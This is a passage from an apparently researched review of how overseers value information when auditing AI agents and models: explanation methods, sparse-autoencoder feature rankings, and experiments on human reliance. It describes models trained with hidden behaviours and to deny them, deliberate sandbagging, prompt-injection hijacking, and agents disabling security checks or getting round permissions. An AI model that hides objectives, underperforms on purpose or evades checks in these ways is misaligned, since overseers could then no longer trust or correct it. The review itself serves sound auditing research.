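In the middle row, the suite gives the overseer new evidence, but it hardly matters. If one source raises an alarm and the other clears the agent, the chance of a flaw is 10.2%, which is so close to the 10% threshold that releasing and holding the agent are almost equally good.

An AI system that is excellent by itself may therefore be a poor assistant. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, whose scores reflect the value of the AI's information on its own. An assistant should be judged by the value of its information combined with the person's.

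The method assumes that any information people use will show up in their decisions. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, states this assumption directly. The assumption is doubtful when there are only two actions. If an overseer thinks one agent has a 12% chance of a flaw and another has a 90% chance, but takes the same action on both, the record won't show the difference. The calculation will then count some evidence as new even though the overseer had already taken it into account. Asking for a probability with each decision reduces this problem.

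### Highlighting what the person has missed

Guo, Wu and colleagues turned complementary value into a kind of explanation called ILIV-SHAP. It adapts SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. SHAP imagines revealing the features to the model one at a time and averages how much each one changes the prediction over every possible order. With *m* features, the score for feature *i* is

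$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(W(S \cup \{i\}) - W(S)\big)$$

In ordinary SHAP, *W(S)* is the model's average prediction given only the features in *S*. ILIV-SHAP keeps the formula but redefines *W(S)* as how much that prediction would improve an ideal decision-maker's payoff in cases like this one, if the decision-maker already knew the person's own decision.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from its age and the quality of its materials. When a buyer already has their own guess, a prediction from age alone adds nothing, one from quality alone adds 4 points, and one from both adds 6. Age adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 1. Quality adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its score is 5. Ordinary SHAP might give age the higher score because old houses are much cheaper, even though the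 buyer already knew that.

To calculate these scores, the designer needs a record of decisions people made without help on the same task. A score measures what people like the reader usually miss, which may not be what this reader has missed.

### The house-price experiment

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP on 421 people in the United States, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. For each house, participants saw six features and made a guess, then saw an AI's prediction and revised their guess. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, by renaming them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altering their scales, so that people couldn't make sense of them.

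One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. By their calculation, the first had nearly twice as much complementary information. Participants saw no explanation, a standard SHAP table, or the same table with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP scored highly. The results measure how much the revised guesses reduced the average percentage error.

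| Model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Used only the four understandable features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the first model, the new highlights reduced the error by about 1 point more than either alternative, while the standard explanation was no better than none. With the second model, the highlights made the result about 1 point worse. That model added little to what people already knew, and labeling the highlights as valuable new information may have led them to count familiar facts twice. A designer should probably leave the highlights out when the complementary value is low.

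The other hypothesis was that people would do better with the model that had more complementary information. Averaged over the three displays, the reductions were 6.24 and 5.96 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw no explanation did slightly better with the model that had less complementary information. The information seems to have helped only when the display highlighted it.

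Two aspects of the study limit what an overseer can conclude from it. The researchers built the complementarity into the design by disguising features, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They also treated the 840 guesses, made by 70 people, as independent in their significance tests. If some people are consistently better than others at revising their guesses, the 1-point advantage is less certain than the tests indicate.

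Guo, Wu and colleagues also looked at an existing dataset in which 1,088 people answered questions before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI had the most complementary information on questions about art, and people's errors fell most there. But errors fell more on questions about cities, where the AI had the least complementary information, than on questions about census data. Across the four tasks, people achieved between about 12% and 37% of the theoretically available improvement.

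### X-rays and deepfakes

Guo, Wu and colleagues then applied the calculation to chest X-rays, using blood tests as evidence of whether a patient had heart problems. They compared five image models with radiologists' written reports. Each model captured at least 20% of the available information that the reports lacked, and the reports also contained information that the models lacked. One model was the most informative at every decision threshold the researchers tried, so a hospital could prefer it without deciding how bad a missed case is.

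The radiologists' "decisions" were labels that a program extracted from their reports. A report may leave out things the radiologist would consider if asked about heart problems, so the models' complementary value to a real radiologist may be lower than measured.

The other analysis used data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos had been altered with AI (deepfakes). They gave a probability, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer.

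| Source | Share of the available information |
|---|---|
| People alone | about 15% |
| People after seeing the AI's prediction | about 30% |
| The AI's prediction | about 65% |

People could see the AI's prediction, yet their final answers contained less than half as much information as it did. An explanation might point out a flickering face, for example, which was a useful clue that the AI's predictions mostly reflected and people's judgements mostly didn't. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* proposes directing people's attention to such clues, but neither study tested whether this would help them detect deepfakes.

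### New information that changes no action

These analyses score guesses and beliefs by squared error, so any improvement in accuracy counts, even if it would not change the overseer's action. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) tested how much improving accuracy differs from improving decisions. They combined an AI's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists, who looked for five conditions. For each of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs, they measured whether the cases where the radiologist most improved the prediction were also those where the radiologist's reading was most valuable for the decision.

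| Payoffs | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of error equally bad | 0.48 |
| Missing a condition five times as bad | −0.05 |
| False alarms five times as bad | −0.11 |

With the same readings and the same model, but a very heavy penalty for false alarms, 18 of the 25 pairs had no decision value, because the radiologist could almost never move the probability past the high threshold for acting. Even where a radiologist disagreed most strongly with the model, the disagreement had no decision value in about 97% of cases.

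This also affects which cases people should review. With equal payoffs and enough time to review a tenth of cases, choosing them by the expected value of the radiologist's reading added 8.8 correct decisions per hundred cases. Choosing the cases where the radiologist would probably add most to the prediction added 4.6, slightly more than the 3.9 from choosing at random.

Shah and colleagues make the same criticism of ILIV-SHAP, because dividing value among features doesn't show whether any of them would change the action. The criticism is fair for the house-price study, but the formula accepts any payoff function. If an overseer used the payoffs for releasing and holding an agent, the formula would assign value only to information that could change that choice.

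### Training a language model to find what is missing

Much of what an overseer could read is free text, which has no ready-made list of features. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read a text alongside an existing recommendation and name the findings that the recommendation does not reflect. For a coding agent, the text might be a log and the recommendation might be an automated risk score.

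The training has three steps:

1. A language model lists the findings in a set of past texts. A statistical model then estimates how each finding changes the probability of the outcome, given the recommendation.
2. For each text, the researchers find the smallest set of findings that would most improve the decision beyond the recommendation. They train the language model to produce that set, or an empty list if nothing would help enough.
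3. The model then practises on its own answers. It earns a reward in proportion to the improvement, and no reward if it names a finding that isn't in the text.

An ideal decision-maker who had only the recommendation would gain accuracy on all three of the real tasks the researchers tried.

| Task | Recommendation alone | With ComplLLM's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Heart problems, from X-ray reports | 81.9% | 83.9% |
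| Toxic replies by a chatbot | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| Acceptance of scientific papers, from reviews | 62.7% | 69.2% |

The researchers asked 232 people to judge whether a chatbot's replies were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation from one demographic group of human raters. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% with ComplLLM's findings. A direct prediction from another model didn't help (48.2%), although an ideal decision-maker would have gained at least as much from it as from ComplLLM's findings. Findings that another method chose without regard to the recommendation didn't help either (48.0%).

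This is the best evidence here that complementary findings can help people, but participants' baseline accuracy was very low. The recommendation shown to everyone was right 84.7% of the time across the dataset, so participants would probably have done far better by copying it. The findings raised participants' accuracy by 11 points, but would have added only about 3 points for someone who already used the recommendation well. Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that when people do worse than a simple fixed strategy, a large gain may reflect a badly designed task. Participants may have had their own idea of what "toxic" means, and may have learned the raters' standard from findings such as "promotes or condones violence".

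In a smaller test, a language model given a paper and its human reviews predicted acceptance correctly 76.6% of the time. Adding ComplLLM's findings from the same reviews raised this to 78.9%. The findings contained no information beyond what was in the model's inputs, so the explanation helped because the model hadn't extracted everything from them. Two doctors who reviewed ComplLLM's findings for six patients mostly judged them medically sensible, though one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart trouble.

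### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a simpler account, arguing that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI predicts that there is a way through, and a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds and spend time only on the mazes the AI got wrong. Even a weak AI can help if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person identifies 80% of pictures correctly and an AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts the correct 10% and is right on 80% of the rest, for a total of 82%.

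When an AI highlights words in a film review to explain its prediction, the reader still has to read the whole review to check whether the prediction is right. The AI may highlight several compliments and predict that the review is positive, although the critic goes on to condemn the film.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so knowing the results could have influenced their classification.

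Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that explanations can be useful for more than verification. An explanation can also show when the AI is likely to be reliable. Suppose a tool for spotting faulty code has read the customer's configuration file in half of cases. It is right 95% of the time when it has read the file and 50% when it hasn't, while a reviewer is right 75% of the time either way. If the explanation shows whether the tool read the file, the reviewer can follow the tool when it did and their own judgement when it didn't. The reviewer doesn't have to verify any answers, and the team is right 85% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the tool alone and 75% for the reviewer alone.

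Fok and Weld might call this partial verification, since they describe verifiability as a spectrum. But if any evidence about whether the AI is right counts as verification, their claim is roughly that explanations help when they are informative.

The two sides also measure success differently. Fok and Weld ask whether the team beats both of its members, while Guo, Ustun and Hullman ask whether the decision improves at all. The deception experiment is a failure by the first standard and a gain of up to 10 points by the second. ComplLLM's 60.9% is also an improvement, but it is well below the recommendation's own accuracy. None of these experiments shows people beating the AI with an explanation they couldn't verify, so Fok and Weld's claim still works as a practical rule, though it is wrong in principle. When a coding agent reports a fault, an overseer should first ask for a short test that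 reproduces it. When nobody can verify the answer in time, as with a prediction of how customers will use an agent, complementary information is the better guide.

### Problems of estimation

All these values depend on how signals, decisions and outcomes are related, which the overseer has to estimate from past cases. Treating each input as a separate signal fails when inputs are long or complex. No two logs are identical, for example, so each log in the data has exactly one outcome, and the estimate will falsely imply that an ideal decision-maker would never be wrong.

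Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this overfitting by grouping similar inputs. They estimate the probability of each outcome within each group on half of the data, then check the resulting decisions on the other half. They keep the best-performing grouping among those that do nearly as well on the second half as on the first. However, a person who sees the original log may notice details that the grouping has removed, so the calculated maximum is no longer an upper bound on what people could achieve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore say that a trial should show participants the grouped version too, which is hard to do with logs or images.

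Guo, Wu and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcome and treat its probabilities as the ideal decision-maker's beliefs. The estimated value of information then depends on which model they use. On the same X-ray data, the images' estimated value was 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 with three standard methods, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1. They prove that one kind of error in such estimates is at most twice the model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the true frequencies. For these three methods, that limit is between about 0.05 and 0.08, nearly as large as some of the estimated values. An overseer therefore shouldn't choose between two explanations because of a small difference in their estimated value.

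Rare findings are even harder to measure. ComplLLM drops any finding that appears in fewer than 10 or 20 texts, depending on the dataset, because it can't estimate their effect. The researchers checked the dropped findings and saw no clear loss of accuracy. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, so missing a rare sign of a disastrous flaw would barely change it. An overseer should list such signs by hand and always show them.

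People may also know things that aren't in the recorded inputs, such as something the agent's developers told them. To test for this, one can check whether an ideal decision-maker who already has all the recorded inputs performs better when also given people's decisions. If so, Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the inputs and the decisions together as the upper bound. The test can only detect private knowledge that affected people's decisions.

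Finally, the overseer may not learn the outcome in every case. A company finds out how an agent behaves with customers only if it releases the agent, so its records mostly cover agents already judged safe. Estimates from those records of what an explanation adds could be badly wrong for the agents that people hold back. Before relying on these estimates, the company should investigate a random sample of the held agents thoroughly enough to establish which ones were flawed.

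## Choosing which internal features of a model to inspect

An overseer with access to a model's internals can also inspect the computations behind its answers. This could be useful because those computations might show traces of a flaw that the model's written output hides. But the internals contain far more information than the logs, and most of it has no bearing on any decision the overseer has to make.

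### What a feature is, and how many there are

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the model turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. OpenAI says people can often interpret these features. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or by asking a language model to do so.

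A feature's name is only a guess about what the feature represents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) treats a feature as a candidate for analysis that may not correspond to any concept. Some features look coherent on their strongest examples but stop activating when someone rewords the text. A feature named "disabling security checks" might therefore fail to activate when the coding agent disables them in an unfamiliar way.

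*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses an autoencoder with 2 million features. An overseer who spent one minute reading about each feature would need about 33,000 hours, or 17 working years, to get through them all, and could read about roughly 240 in a four-hour afternoon.

### The usual rankings

The simplest method ranks features by how strongly they activate on a set of prompts. Another compares two versions of a model, such as before and after extra training, and ranks features by how much their activity changed.

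The third ranking, attribution, starts from a particular answer and estimates how much each feature contributed to it. Let *a* be the activations at a token, *ā* their usual average, *dᵢ* the direction that represents feature *i*, and *g* the rate at which the answer's loss changes as the activations change. (The loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability.) Then

$$\text{attribution}_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

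Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.3. Its attribution is 0.6, so returning it to its average would make the answer about 55% as likely. Measuring this effect directly would require a separate run for each of the 2 million features. The formula approximates the effect for all of them with one calculation of *g*.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the last two rankings on a model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad health advice. They tested the top 100 features from each ranking by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. More of the features chosen by attribution changed how often the model misbehaved, and their average effect was larger. They point out that the features that changed most between two models may not cause the behaviour. Looking only for increases can also miss causes.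 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some of the features that fell most after training on bad advice were linked to good behaviour.

None of these rankings accounts for what the overseer might do. In the release example, 6% of agents are flawed, and the overseer should hold an agent if its chance of a flaw exceeds 10%. The table shows four invented features.

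| Feature | Why it might attract attention | Active in flawed agents | Active in sound agents | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python indentation | Strongest activation | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The company's house style | Largest change in training | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Hurrying to finish a task | Highest attribution to disabling a check | 95% | 80% | 0 |
| Getting round permissions | Not near the top of any ranking | 60% | 2% | 3.05 |

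The third feature may well be a cause of the flaw, but it is so common in sound agents that seeing it raises the chance of a flaw only to 7%. Attribution also needs an example of the bad behaviour, and an overseer who has watched the agent disable a security check probably already has enough reason to hold the agent. Knowing the cause could still help engineers choose a repair, which is a different decision.

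Ranking features by the last column would be better, but the company can't estimate those values because only three of its last fifty agents were flawed. If each of 2 million features had a 6% chance of being active in any given agent, about 24 of them would be active in exactly those three agents by chance. The usual rankings are therefore best used to make a shortlist, which someone then has to test by steering or on new agents.

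### Comparing a model with several others

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che try to improve the shortlist by removing ordinary features. They train one dictionary on four reference models and use it to reconstruct the activations of a new model. They then train a second dictionary on whatever the first failed to reconstruct, so that ordinary features don't take up space needed for unusual ones.

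To test this, they gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. They also tried older methods on one of the models. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the highest-ranked relevant feature was 12th, and with a dictionary trained jointly on two models, it was 9th.

An overseer who can read 240 features would reach the twelfth-ranked feature only eleven minutes after the first. Wu and Che also ranked features by how much more active they were on prompts related to the objective than on control prompts, so an auditor using this ranking needs some idea of where to look. A flaw that all the reference models share would count as normal.

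### An audit for toxic training data

Guo, Ustun and Hullman seem to have run the only direct test of the value of features to a decision. They trained two small language models, one on toxic online comments and one on harmless comments. For each test case, they picked one of the two at random and had it continue a piece of text. The overseer saw the text and the continuation and had to say whether the model was the toxic one. Some overseers also saw descriptions of one to five of the most important features out of the 8,192 in a sparse autoencoder.

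The theoretical value of the features, meaning what an ideal decision-maker would gain from them, rose as their number increased to three and then levelled off. Three features alone gave nearly all the value available from everything displayed, but actual decisions improved much less than an ideal decision-maker's would have.

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
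|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 5 |

The theoretical calculation alone would suggest stopping at three features, but this overseer kept improving with the fourth and fifth. Perhaps those two features repeated evidence that the overseer had failed to use the first time. Guo and colleagues suggest training overseers to use more of the information they see.

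The overseer, however, was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model that had also written the feature descriptions, and a model may be a poor substitute for a person. In a different task, *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) found a correlation of 0.497 between a model's scores and 400 judgements by 15 crowd workers, so one set of scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. A little of the gain may also come from the wording of the prompts, because the prompt with features described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst and the published prompt without features did not.

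The study may understate the value of features because each decision rested on a single text, whereas a real auditor can test the same model on as many texts as time allows. If an overseer is right 60% of the time on one text and the mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 101 texts is right about 98% of the time. A gain of 4 points per text could then save a lot of testing.

### Which parts of a transcript to explain

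*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer tool that writes prose instead of listing features. It trains two models together, one that writes a short paragraph about the activations at a token and another that tries to reconstruct the activations from the paragraph. The paragraphs are easier to read than lists of features, but each takes about 130 tokens to write, so explaining every token of a long transcript is impractical.

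Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied which tokens to explain. They first explained every token in four sets of transcripts, producing 4.7 million explanations. Two sets contained attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions, one contained lies, and one came from models trained to conceal a secret word. A language model then judged whether each explanation was about the relevant threat.

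They compared several rankings that an auditor could calculate before obtaining any explanation. Thirteen used signals from the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token or the size of its activations. Others combined two of these signals. The simplest ranking used only a token's place in the conversation, for example whether it was in the user's message or in the formatting just before the reply. The next table gives the share of relevant explanations when the auditor is limited to eight, averaged over the ten combinations of model and dataset in which relevant explanations were scarce.

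| How the eight tokens were chosen | Share relevant |
|---|---|
| Place in the conversation | 0.491 |
| Selected pair of signals | 0.392 |
| At random | 0.191 |

A single signal could fail badly at the top of the list. In seven of the ten combinations, the token that the strongest signal ranked first never had a relevant explanation. Some signals peak at tokens, such as the first in the text, where a few numbers are very large whatever the text is about.

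Torrielli and colleagues count an audit as successful if it yields at least one relevant explanation. With a budget of 5% of tokens, choosing by place achieved 99.5% of the success rate of explaining everything on one hijacking set and 95.8% on the secret words, compared with 76.1% and 59.4% for random choice. On the lies, where the evidence was spread over the whole conversation, choosing by place achieved 81.3%. When success required three relevant explanations, its results fell to 78.5% on the hijacking set and 56.8% on the secret words.

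A relevant explanation may still be no use to an overseer. In the other hijacking set, the model had instructions to guard an access code, so explanations mentioned the code whether or not anybody was attacking. Between 68% and 86% of all explanations counted as relevant, and even random choice scored 100%, but a relevant explanation would hardly help an overseer decide whether an attack had happened. The secret words are better evidence because, on prompts that contained none of them, explanations contained the model's own word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so they did distinguish between models.

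The ranking by place also required labelled examples to establish where the threat appears in each dataset. An attacker who knew the ranking could presumably put the threat somewhere else.

### Finding planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested features alongside other tools in a full investigation. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

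The investigator could not have read all the features, so the researchers filtered them. They ran each model on 50 general prompts and kept the 50 most active features at every token. A language model then discarded features that concerned only grammar or formatting, and dropped any token whose remaining features had no common theme. This procedure ranks features by activation strength and then filters them for readability, without regard to which behaviours would matter most.

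| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text continuation, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Replies with forced opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
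| Replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the autoencoder's features and 8 of 16 with them, because the features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. With each of two helper tools, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

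Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". For a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator saw this feature but kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Other tools hurt the investigation by taking up the investigator's effort. In runs where it read the Petri summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as in runs without them, and in half of the runs with summaries it used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

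The success rates are generous because the scoring doesn't penalise the nine other guesses, and a real overseer would have to follow up all ten. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly finds that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how easy the model is to audit.

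### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for behaviours that had arisen naturally. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code because of the names of two parameters. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters.

In one study, AI predictors judged whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some predictors could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or a similar tool that answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor. The tools usually picked up both the altered part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

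This is a setback for feature inspection, since all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the task was artificial, because anyone with access to the model could change the prompt and see how the model's behaviour changed. An overseer who suspects that one line of the coding agent's instructions makes it careless should delete the line and run the agent again before looking at any features.

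### Human auditors

The investigators in these 2026 experiments were all AI systems. People have rarely played similar games, because a person who has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

A later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), went worse. A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours trying to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and classified only one correctly. The auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models, largely because an opposing team had given these models odd but irrelevant habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors studied sparse autoencoders only after they knew which models were underperforming.

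*DECODE* (2026) introduced a visual tool that lets people check automated interpretations. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested an interpretability tool on people but collected only their subjective ratings after short sessions. No 2026 study seems to have measured whether human auditors find more hidden behaviours when they are given well-chosen features to inspect.

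### The case for exploring

Many researchers would object to estimating a feature's value before inspecting it, because they look inside models to find out what is there. A value-of-information calculation ignores flaws that nobody has listed, so it would rule out the inspections most likely to change how people think about a model.

It is hard to see how anyone could have assigned a value to either of the following discoveries beforehand. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also studied a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. To their surprise, the feature with the highest attribution was the same as in the malicious model, a feature for provocative, over-the-top language. Wu and Che found a group of features that nobody had planted in the model Qwen-2.5, concerned with emergency powers and suspending the media. Weakening this group cut the share of answers on social issues that stressed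 law and order from 100% to 42%.

The objection is right about single inspections, but a company can still estimate the value of exploration over many of them. It can set aside some hours for exploring, much as it reserves some tests for random tasks, and record what they produce. Suppose it spends an hour exploring each of fifty agents and counts each hour as a loss of 1 point. The exploration reveals one serious flaw that every other check missed, saving 90 points, and leads to two needless holds, losing 20 in total. That is a gain of 1.4 points per agent, or 0.4 after subtracting the point for the hour. One discovery in fifty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9, so the company would need a longer record before relying on the figure. An interesting discovery that changed no decision would count for nothing here, although a research team might reasonably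 count it.

Random tasks reveal common faults because they come from customers' real work, but choosing features at random would be a poor way to explore. If 20 of 2 million features are connected with a flaw, reading 200 at random has a 0.2% chance of including even one. Searching for odd behaviour seems more promising. Karvonen and colleagues have a model answer tens of thousands of prompts, flag anything unexpected and run experiments to find the cause, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours without anyone knowing what triggered them, though the method still needs comparison with other ways of auditing.

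A serious weakness of a record of discoveries is that finding nothing may mean either that the agents were sound or that the explorers searched badly. To tell these apart, a company can occasionally include an agent with a planted flaw, without warning the explorers, and measure how often they find it. This rate will probably overstate how often they find real flaws, because some planted behaviours in AuditBench's models seem much easier to find than others, and nobody knows whether real flaws resemble the easy ones or the hard ones.

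## How people use the information they are given

The calculations so far mostly assume that the overseer takes the best action after every result. Real overseers sometimes ignore an alarm, or accept a wrong verdict that they would have rejected on their own. The information can therefore be worth far less than calculated, and sometimes its value is negative.

### Results across many experiments

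The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical summary of earlier research (a meta-analysis). It covers 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. These reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. (The meta-analysis calls the experiments "studies", while a later reanalysis uses that word for the papers.) Each effect size is a difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation of people's scores.

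| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 |
| The AI, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies that report a gain.

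People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds improved from 81% to 90% with its help. People spotting fake hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69%, but would have done better by copying the AI every time.

The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, the average effect of combining them was −0.25 in the 142 comparisons with explanations and −0.21 in the 228 without. Compared with people alone, the average effects were 0.62 and 0.65. This is only weak evidence about any particular explanation, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments on different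 tasks, and it pools explanations that told people something new with explanations that didn't.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same papers and found that only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, the average effect was −0.31. With both, it was +0.30, though the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. (They count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original table has 142.) None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the result. But it makes sense that people need to see when an AI was wrong before they can learn when to doubt it, and overseers may not find out for months, if at all.

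### An experiment on fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared several displays on the realistic task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini chatbot was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the truth.

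The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers. A majority vote of the workers was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix.

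The researchers then routed sentences by confidence, keeping the AI's verdict when it was confident and using people's verdicts otherwise. At a confidence threshold of 62%, people decided 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the workers' majority vote was right on 71.3%, so routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so this probably overstates the gain a little.

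Next, they tested ten conditions on sentences where the AI was unsure, with a separate group of about 72 workers for each. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as the search results alone, the results with the selected quotations (the evidence), or combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table gives individual workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the conditions.

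| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.) Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, workers over-relied on it and did much worse than they would have unaided. Showing the evidence alone didn't cause this over-reliance, perhaps because the quotations could be accurate and useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

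Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. The result is not especially strong, since with nine displays there is up to a 19% chance that at least one would show a difference this significant by luck. Accuracy was 68.7% with the search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither clearly different from working unaided. Every display also slowed workers down, which reduces its net value.

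The best display depends on which cases people receive. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, the fuller display would beat the evidence alone wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Routing sends people the cases where the AI is least reliable, which is where its verdict does the most harm. An overseer should therefore test a display on the cases that reviewers will get.

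### How practice changed the results

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with more workers to get enough ratings for a majority vote. This repeated condition, combined with routing, gave the study's best result, 91.3%. They later ran another round, when the workers had more practice.

| Method | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing, with unaided workers from the first round | 89.3% |
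| Routing, with workers who saw the evidence | 91.3% |
| Routing in the last round, unaided | 90.3% |
| Routing in the last round, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Routing in the last round, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

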